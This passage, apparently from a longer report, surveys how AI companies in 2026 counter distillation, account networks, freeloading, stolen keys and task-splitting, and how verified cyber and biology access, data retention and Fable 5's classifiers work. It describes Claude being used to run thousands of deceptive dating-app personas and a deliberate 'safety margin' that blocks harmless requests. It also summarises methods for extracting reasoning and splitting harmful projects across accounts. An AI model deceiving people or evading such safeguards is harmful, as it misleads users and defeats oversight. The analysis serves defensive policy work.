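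Anthropic has therefore also tried to make the outputs less useful for training. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Laboratories have found ways around some of these measures. One tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

### Reports from OpenAI, Google and the US government

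Other companies also complained in February. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to the policy journal Just Security. Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries, according to the security publication Lawfare. That is far fewer than in most of Anthropic's cases, and a single account limited to 50 requests a minute could have sent them all in a day and a half.

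In April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign organisations based mainly in China of running "industrial-scale" campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He argued that companies that build on distillation may not keep their gains as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare doubted that the White House plan would worry the laboratories much. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. The government's legal options were limited, however, because existing export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in June in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

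The most practical government response was a joint advisory in September from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It added use that doesn't fit the customer to the signals Anthropic had described. Examples are new accounts that go straight to their maximum and a personal subscription that handles as much traffic as a large business. The agencies also urged model developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see, because a campaign spread over several companies can look small to each of them.

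Their most questionable advice was to subtly alter responses to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. A user who is wrongly refused knows it and can complain, but one who unknowingly gets a degraded answer might put it into a report or a piece of software. If companies do this at all, they need much better evidence than they would for an ordinary block.

### What the accused companies replied

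None of the three laboratories named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation, and Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters in June. The dispute intensified in July, after Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its new Kimi K3 model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports his remark and outside researchers' complaints that officials had offered no evidence. Some of the researchers added that "theft" was the wrong word because nobody owns the copyright in a model's outputs. China's Ministry of Commerce also cited the short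 interval in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It called the accusations baseless and a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

The timing argument somewhat weakens the specific claim about Fable, but less than Xian suggested, because Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 in June and a laboratory can add distilled data late in training. The argument doesn't apply to the older Claude models that Moonshot had allegedly been using for months. Still, Anthropic's September account gives the Fable claim little support. In it, Anthropic described campaigns against Opus models, said that only one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and reported that Zhipu gave up on Fable's hacking abilities because of the safeguards.

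The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory supports the claim, but its lists need careful reading. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, yet R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 not until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, though they don't say so.

Outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions and that industry partners had seen some of the same actors, but it published no logs, and the one prompt it printed in February was an approximation. Metadata that leads to named researchers would be strong evidence if others could examine it. It is even less certain how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected, so a large effect is plausible, but those experiments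 didn't measure the effect on the Chinese models.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter. Fortune (2026) noted that the company agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries for training. That history may weaken its moral position, but it doesn't affect the evidence about the accounts.

### How companies link accounts

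To stop a network of accounts, a company has to recognise that the accounts are connected. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Network addresses and similar prompts can also link accounts. None of these is strong evidence alone, because unrelated users can have them in common too.

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and one operator controls 1,000 of them. Investigators have caught one and are looking for others on the same network. Half of the operator's accounts use that network, and so does one in every 1,000 other accounts.

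| What the accounts share with the one already caught | Operator's accounts found | Strangers' accounts found | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | About 10,000 | 5% |
| Network and hour of opening | 250 | About 10 | 96% |

The second row assumes that accounts being opened in the same hour is as common in each group as accounts sharing the network. A ban based on the network alone would mostly affect people uninvolved in the abuse, but the two signals together look reliable enough to act on.

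Matching signals across accounts are weaker evidence of abuse when those signals aren't independent among honest users, and often they aren't. If a lecturer tells 30 students to open accounts during a class, all 30 will sign up from the university's network in the same hour. They may then paste in the same prompt from the assignment sheet, so that network, sign-up time and prompt all match for one innocent reason. Popular coding tools cause a similar problem by attaching the same long instructions to every user's requests. A shared payment card is better evidence, though a firm's finance department may use one card for dozens of staff.

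Links can also form chains. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, a simple program will group all three, even though A and C have nothing in common. One busy virtual private network can link thousands of users this way. A sensible system gives less weight to anything many people share and requires several separate links before it treats two accounts as one.

A correctly identified network may still include people who have done nothing worse than buy from a reseller. Anthropic traced one account to proxies that a banned network had also used, and found that the account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them was drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. In Alibaba's case, some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A company that links accounts can therefore find the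 reseller without learning whose requests it has been answering.

Stolen keys cause the opposite problem, because the attacker is using a genuine customer's account. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing such an account punishes the victim, so the company needs to replace the key instead.

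Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one by one. This makes sense when operators keep spare accounts, but it also means that wrongly linking an account to an organisation can do more harm. As an intermediate step, Anthropic can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail.

### Misuse in harmless pieces

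Distillation is hard to detect partly because each request can be acceptable on its own. The approximate prompt that Anthropic published is a request for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which many honest analysts also want.

Brown and colleagues warned that attackers can split dangerous projects into harmless-looking tasks, and built a benchmark to measure this. They needed questions that leading models consistently refuse and that weaker, freely available models can't answer, so that an attacker who got the answer by splitting up a question must have had real help from the stronger model. They found that splitting worked well as an attack, and proposed defences that judge each request together with the user's earlier ones.

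If the memory covers only one account, however, an attacker can get around it by using several. A project of 60 questions spread evenly over 20 accounts leaves only three in each history. The company has to link the accounts to see the questions together, and any mistake in linking will make the combined history misleading. For example, a group of students' questions about toxins could look like one person's plan.

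Abuse detection that relies on past conversations works only if those conversations are stored. Anthropic described a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid their conversations by using a service that had arranged for no data to be kept. Such arrangements make abuse harder to detect, but hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want them.

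A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude sent about 2.36 million messages. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and nothing in a single exchange showed that the people on the other end believed they were talking to a human and were paying to continue. Message volume on that scale, together with the studio's many throwaway accounts, is much easier to notice than the deception.

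### Free access, repackaged

A cheaper alternative to proxy networks is to use the limited free access that many AI services offer through their websites and apps. Programmers have written software that turns this access into an API for other programs. One such project made a coding assistant out of the customer-support chatbot of Chipotle, a restaurant chain.

In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 of these open-source projects, which together drew on 64 services. Of the 62 services whose terms they could read, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved. The projects contained 1,588 routes to a model, and 19.1% of the routes could choose or rotate between accounts. When one account's free allowance runs out, the software switches to the next, so a user with ten free accounts gets ten allowances.

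Software that rotates accounts used to require some skill to write, but now anyone can download it. Hou and colleagues report that 93% of the projects they counted dated from 2026, which suggests rapid growth, although some older projects may have disappeared before the count. Attention was very uneven, with ten projects holding 89% of the stars awarded by users of the code-sharing site GitHub. The study counted projects, not the people or requests behind them, so it doesn't show how much free use the services lose.

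### Weekly limits on coding subscriptions

Many people can also share one account. This is tempting when a subscription has a fixed monthly price, because the extra use costs the company money but not the customer. Anthropic's subscriptions already had limits that reset every five hours. In July 2025, the company announced weekly limits for Pro and Max subscribers starting on 28 August, including a separate one for Opus 4 on the Max plans.

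Anthropic said it was introducing the new limits because some subscribers were running Claude Code, its coding agent, around the clock, and others were sharing accounts or reselling access. It said that one user had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan, and that the limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

A weekly limit can catch round-the-clock use that a five-hour limit misses. A week contains nearly 34 five-hour periods. Someone who works 40 hours uses about eight of them, while a nonstop program or a group sharing an account across time zones can use them all. If the weekly limit equals twelve full periods, the 40-hour worker never reaches it, and the nonstop account loses almost two-thirds of its use. However, an honest developer who leaves an agent working overnight loses just as much as a reseller, because the limit depends only on the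 amount of use.

A weekly limit also doesn't stop anyone from buying more subscriptions, each with its own weekly allowance. The NSA, CISA and FBI found that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The limit then mainly makes heavy use more expensive. That is enough to protect Anthropic from a customer who pays $200 and uses tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but it won't deter a large company.

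### Users who come back

When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's groups of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts of the platform for life-science researchers and had partners take down the networks that disguised the platform's location. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. In the ban test described earlier, each new account was assumed to take ten days, which now seems too long for operators of this kind.

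The most serious known case of a returning user involved only two accounts. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about violence. Staff considered telling the police but decided that the conversations didn't show the credible and imminent danger that OpenAI required for a referral. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI discovered the second account after police named the attacker.

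Later that month, OpenAI wrote to the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible and would have reported the first account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

No one can know whether detecting the second account earlier would have changed anything, but it would at least have given OpenAI another chance to reconsider. The signals that expose a network are little use here, because one person with a new email address sends no coordinated traffic and repeats no template. To recognise that person, a company has to keep something that identifies the people it has banned, such as a phone number or a device record, and check every new user against it. Relatives who share a computer with a banned user would then come under suspicion too.

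## Separate access for verified users, 2026

A company that knows who is behind an account can relax its safeguards for that person as well as enforce a ban. This matters most in cybersecurity. A penetration tester, whom a firm pays to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, may ask a model for exactly what a criminal would, and the two cases differ in who is asking and whether they have permission. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a repair or a break-in.

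Checking identities helps by changing the mix of people in each group. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and 500 of them are criminals. The company offers looser safeguards to anyone who passes a check. If 80% of the honest users and 4% of the criminals apply and pass, the groups look like this:

| | Honest users | Criminals | Share who are criminals |
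|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| Verified | 7,600 | 20 | 0.3% |
| Unverified | 1,900 | 480 | 20% |

The company now has good reason to answer the verified group and refuse the unverified one. But the 1,900 honest unverified people are in a group that looks four times as suspicious as before, so it matters a great deal who can pass the check.

### OpenAI's programme, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2

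OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and teams that needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI offered this model first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

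GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the answer to one request depended on the user's access. The user wanted a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and suggested safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site has the flaw. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit but refused to run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it and, in OpenAI's demonstration, broke into a test server. The request did not prove that the user had permission to attack the server, so OpenAI was relying on its earlier vetting of the customer.

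OpenAI said that it meant GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. At the middle access level, the safeguards still blocked stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access. Its first level, Daybreak Blue, is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit development. At the end of November, OpenAI set out what each level unlocks:

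| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
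| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue therefore helps mainly with older models. A Blue user who moves from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol goes back to the standard safeguards. Individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher currently has no ordinary way to get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2.

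Daybreak stays off after approval until someone switches it on. An administrator chooses which employees or projects can use it, and people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through a ChatGPT login also have to turn it on themselves. This keeps the standard safeguards in place for work that doesn't need an exception.

### How OpenAI checks applicants

OpenAI says individual applicants must be at least 18, pay for a suitable plan, verify their identity and log in with a physical security key. The key works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything a thief could reuse. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify.

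OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different process for organisations. Persona, an identity-verification company, checks the business, and OpenAI then reviews whether it is suitable. Organisations with Red must also make staff log in through a central company system. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

Customers may use Daybreak only for their own security work, on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They can't resell it, pass other people's requests through it or build it into a product for customers. Without this rule, a verified firm could sell access to people OpenAI had never checked, much as the proxy services sold access to the Chinese laboratories. A firm that already serves customers through OpenAI's API has to keep Daybreak in a separate internal project. OpenAI has a partner programme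 for security companies that want to offer something to outsiders.

### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a much smaller group of selected organisations its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could look for flaws in important software (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). The programme began with about 50 participants, and in June Anthropic added 150 more, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

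Anthropic also had a Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the safeguards on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for vetted users. In October, it divided this programme into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the terms in early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
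| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. It is moving existing Glasswing members into this tier without a new review for the models they already use.

For Defense Access, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply their registration details. Red Team Access requires evidence of security testing work. An established testing firm can qualify with, for example, a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration, public information about its services and proof of a recent job.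 An in-house team also has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Verified users need a second approval for each Claude-based service or product they offer customers. A security firm can apply to have its own staff use Claude and give clients a finished report. It can also apply to sell a defensive product whose users never direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

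For verified individuals, the two companies' positions have partly reversed since April. A researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 with reduced safeguards, while a researcher with Daybreak Blue uses GPT-6.2 with the standard safeguards. Anthropic's programme isn't necessarily looser overall, because its reduced safeguards could still block work that the other company's standard safeguards allow.

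### Wide access or a head start

In arguing for wide access, OpenAI said that AI was already helping attackers. It also expected many capable models to become widely available soon, including some that anyone could download, so withholding its own would mainly slow down defenders. OpenAI said it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, said that nobody should be picking winners and losers in cybersecurity. The company wanted to rely on clear criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them over time so that small teams could qualify as well as large ones.

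Anthropic argued that Glasswing gave defenders time to repair critical software before similar models reached everyone else. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. The company therefore began to offer Mythos's results more widely than Mythos itself. For example, business customers can have the model scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs, but they can't use the scanner to ask for an exploit.

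A head start for a few organisations works well when they maintain software that many people use. If a company fixes a flaw in a web browser, everyone who installs the update benefits. The head start does much less for a hospital with a booking system that only its own staff and contractors maintain, because no Glasswing partner is likely to examine that system. Scanning tools can help the hospital, but a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker who has obtained someone else's code.

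Wide access depends on good checks, and OpenAI's are less objective than its argument suggests. Besides identity and intended use, the company considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, which is a matter of judgement. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that both companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. That seems right, and a defender who is turned down may have to compete with one who was accepted.

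### Defenders who had to wait

The first 50 or so organisations with access to Mythos were mostly US companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). Most of the world's defenders had no access for at least two months. OpenAI's programme is wider, but it didn't initially offer GPT-5.4-Cyber to US government agencies, and Daybreak is still unavailable in some regions.

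People have also lost access because of mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity checks and removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access. In August, OpenAI didn't allow retries or appeals after a failed check. By late November, it sometimes offered another attempt, but its support staff still couldn't overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it.

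Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which makes a mistake easier to correct. Its reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use that tier while they wait.

Some of Anthropic's reasons for refusal have little to do with an applicant's conduct. In October, Anthropic said it considered whether someone could legally compel an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Anthropic could therefore refuse an honest security firm because of the country it operates in, whatever certificates the firm holds.

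### What a check can't establish

A photo ID links an account to a person, and a registration number shows that a business exists. Certificates and published discoveries are evidence of skill. The company has to take the applicant's word for the purpose given on the application form and for many of the promised security measures. No check at sign-up can show what someone will do six months later, or whether the owner of a particular server has agreed to a test.

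The person using a verified account may not be the person who passed the check. In the earlier example, 20 criminals got through verification. If thieves took over 1% of the 7,620 verified accounts in a year, they would gain about 76 accounts, nearly four times as many. Stricter identity checks wouldn't prevent these takeovers, which explains why both companies put so much effort into login security.

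Software raises a harder problem because it usually logs in with an API key, which a thief can copy. Anthropic currently requires API keys for Defense Access to expire within seven days, and from 15 December that tier will require short-lived credentials instead of keys. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* pointed out that if every request needs a physical key, software can't run unattended, but if only the first login needs one, a thief can steal the session afterward.

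### Keeping prompts for 30 days

When a company stops blocking risky requests from verified users, it depends more on noticing misuse afterwards. An exploit may be routine work for a security tester, but it looks more suspicious when followed by questions about hiding from the victim's security software. Anthropic therefore requires members of its verification programme to let it retain their data, unless they have an exemption.

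Anthropic extended this reasoning to ordinary business customers in June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts sent to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors, along with the models' answers, for 30 days. It already stored consumers' conversations, so the change mainly affected organisations with zero data retention, meaning that the provider doesn't keep their requests after answering them. Anthropic wanted to detect people who send hundreds of variations of a prompt until one works, as well as espionage and extortion campaigns that can be seen only by looking at many requests together.

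Anthropic says its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy* put the limit for flagged material at two years.

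If a user spreads a project over 60 days by asking one question a day, a 30-day retention window never holds more than about half of it, unless something gets flagged along the way. A longer window would catch more but would also put more confidential material at risk.

Customers objected almost immediately. The day after the launch, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the new rule. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to officially evaluate the model because Anthropic would have stored the secret questions.

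Businesses in regulated industries had a more lasting difficulty. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a bank or law firm may hold records that only certain people can legally read. If another company starts storing those records, the firm may also have to notify its clients and change its contracts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular and had said in a risk report that it could seriously hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

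In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Either the customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated checks look for patterns across the conversations and report the type and severity of any problem to OpenAI without showing its staff the text. Organisations that want zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber generally have to use this system.

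Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's automated monitoring sends any warnings to the customer instead of to Anthropic's reviewers. The system was not generally available in early December. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for their internal applications.

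Both systems suit a bank that wants to catch a thief using an employee's login. They are weaker when the customer is the abuser. Under Anthropic's version, a dishonest firm would receive the warnings about its own conduct. OpenAI can still act on the signal it receives, but must do so without reading the conversation. Penetration testers' ordinary work looks like an attack, so many of those signals will probably be false, and the customer may have to reveal some of the confidential text to prove that it did nothing wrong.

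### Access for biologists

Anthropic verifies users separately for each field, so someone in the Cyber Verification Program is still subject to the usual biology safeguards.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that when Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it gave access to approved biology researchers as well as Glasswing partners. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now lets verified organisations use its most capable models for internal research. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, also from Anthropic, directs organisations to the program if the safeguards interrupt legitimate work. Opus 5 had no fallback for biology, but the newer Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 on some questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, which has increased the need for the program.

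Anthropic describes this programme as being for organisations. That restriction is easier to defend in biology than in cybersecurity, because most advanced laboratory work takes place inside institutions, while volunteers and freelancers find many security flaws. Still, a self-employed biologist lacks the access route that a freelance security researcher has.

### Do verified users get higher limits?

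Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists higher request limits as a benefit of its cybersecurity programme. When Daybreak customers' requests fail, OpenAI tells them to check whether they have reached a usage or budget limit, so the normal limits evidently still apply. Anthropic's data-storage options don't affect rate limits.

Subscribers who gain access to Mythos get no extra allowance. On Anthropic's Max and Ultra plans, Mythos and Fable together can use up to half the weekly limit, and Pro subscribers have to buy credits to use Mythos at all. The caps of 75 and 25 users for the higher tiers limit how many people have access, not how many requests they can make. In the developer console, an organisation that exceeds its cap loses the special access in every workspace until it removes someone.

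Someone who steals a verified account can use it as heavily as any ordinary account on the same plan, and with fewer safeguards. A company could set a lower limit for exploit requests alone, but a tester examining a large network may need to make many of them in one afternoon.

### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI's age prediction covers far more people and requires no application. The company began rolling it out in ChatGPT in January 2026 to estimate which users are under 18. The estimate is based on the account's age, when and how the person uses it, and their stated age. If the system classifies someone as probably a minor, or can't classify them confidently, ChatGPT applies extra restrictions on material such as graphic violence and sexual role-play. Adults who are wrongly restricted can confirm their age through Persona, for example with a selfie.

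Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million of 100 million users are under 18, and the system restricts 90% of them along with 5% of adults. It would correctly restrict 9 million minors but also 4.5 million adults, who would make up a third of the restricted group. Another million minors would keep the adult version. The restricted adults have a reason to complain and a quick way to fix the mistake, while the minors who were missed have no reason to report it. OpenAI could therefore use complaints to learn a lot about wrongly restricted adults but almost nothing about missed minors.

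Daybreak also keeps the standard safeguards in place for a user who hasn't been verified. But the person has to provide the evidence first, and a failed check can be hard to overturn. The difference is reasonable because a teenager who gets the adult version of ChatGPT may see something unsuitable, while a criminal who gets Daybreak Red could attack a hospital.

The two methods are also beginning to mix. Anthropic says it is using "account trust signals" to refine the safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5, including for people who have never applied to a programme. It doesn't say what the signals are. If two security researchers send the same request and only one gets an answer, the other can't tell which part of their account history led to the refusal.

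## Setting the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, June to December 2026

Most Claude users have never applied for verified access, so Anthropic had to decide what its strongest model would do for people it knew little about. It launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with extra classifiers for this purpose. Fable 5 differs from the restricted Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, so Anthropic could later change what the model would do for Fable users without training a new one.

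The new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI models. The fallback was usually Opus 4.8, and test results in Anthropic's system card suggest how much ability this withholds. ExploitBench divides exploiting a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 steps. On average, Mythos 5 completed 10.75 of them and Opus 4.8 completed 5.56. CyberScoop pointed out that a user who gets Opus 4.8 still has impressive, though not unique, hacking help.

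### Four categories of cybersecurity use

Anthropic began by blocking almost every question about biology. It tried to be more selective in cybersecurity, where much of the work is dual use, meaning that it helps both attackers and defenders. When Fable 5 came back after a suspension in June, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers were supposed to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
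|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
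| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, investigating break-ins | Allow |

The categories depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the help. Defenders also do some of the prohibited work, such as testing whether their security software can be evaded, but Anthropic judged that attackers would gain far more from it. Penetration testers routinely do high-risk work, but a classifier can't verify that they have permission.

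The rule on finding flaws was especially hard to apply because a classifier has to estimate whether other models could find a flaw that nobody has found yet, and the answer changes as those models improve. Anthropic gives a similar example in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, would have been serious in December 2021. Today it would rate zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

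### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a group it calls the safety margin. The margin includes much of the low-risk category and some benign work. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing this would frustrate users, because it wanted to release the model's other abilities without waiting for more precise classifiers. In biology, it estimated that the wait would have been weeks or months.

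The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. One that gets a request just past the classifier will often unlock only help within the margin, such as a routine check for flaws, while the more dangerous help stays blocked.

A hypothetical example shows the drawback of a wider margin. A classifier scores 10,000 cybersecurity requests from 0 to 1, and 100 of them are harmful.

| Block every score above | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
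|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 (0.5%) | 20 |
| 0.5 | 300 (3%) | 5 |
| 0.2 | 900 (9%) | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 blocks 250 more harmless requests and catches 15 more harmful ones, or about 17 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one caught. Lowering it again to 0.2 blocks another 600 harmless requests and catches only four more harmful ones, or 150 for each. This second step makes sense only if missing a harmful request is at least 150 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That might be true if a miss could help someone shut down a hospital and a blocked user still gets a decent answer from Opus. The step would be harder to justify if blocked users got only a refusal.

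A company can also reduce blocks without changing the threshold. Suppose 200 of the 300 harmless requests blocked at 0.5 ask for help finding flaws in source code, and the company decides to allow such requests. Harmless blocks would fall by two-thirds, although the classifier would be no better at recognising attackers. Attackers could now get the same help, but the company would no longer count their requests as misses. Retraining could instead improve the classifier itself, for example by cutting harmless blocks to 100 while still missing only five harmful requests. An announcement of "fewer interventions" could describe either change.

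### What users and developers see

When a classifier flags a request in Claude's apps, an Opus model answers it in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model replied. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. A user who switches back may have to edit the flagged message, because it is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flag pauses the conversation.

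The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user can therefore trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious.

Developers who use the API have to set up fallback themselves. If they don't, the user gets a refusal, which the API labels with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that this refusal has status code 200, which normally means success. Software that checks only for error codes such as 429 could mistake a refusal for a finished answer.

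Developers must request fallback in every call, because no single setting turns it on for a whole account. They can easily miss a call, since a retry button or a secondary agent may build its own requests. If a classifier stops an answer halfway, Opus can continue from the text already on the screen. But if the customer has used up its rate limit for Opus, the fallback fails and the user gets a refusal. A developer who expects many flags therefore needs spare capacity on two models.

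At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for the input when a classifier blocked a request before any output. When Opus had to read a conversation that Fable had already processed, Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price.

### Worse answers without notice

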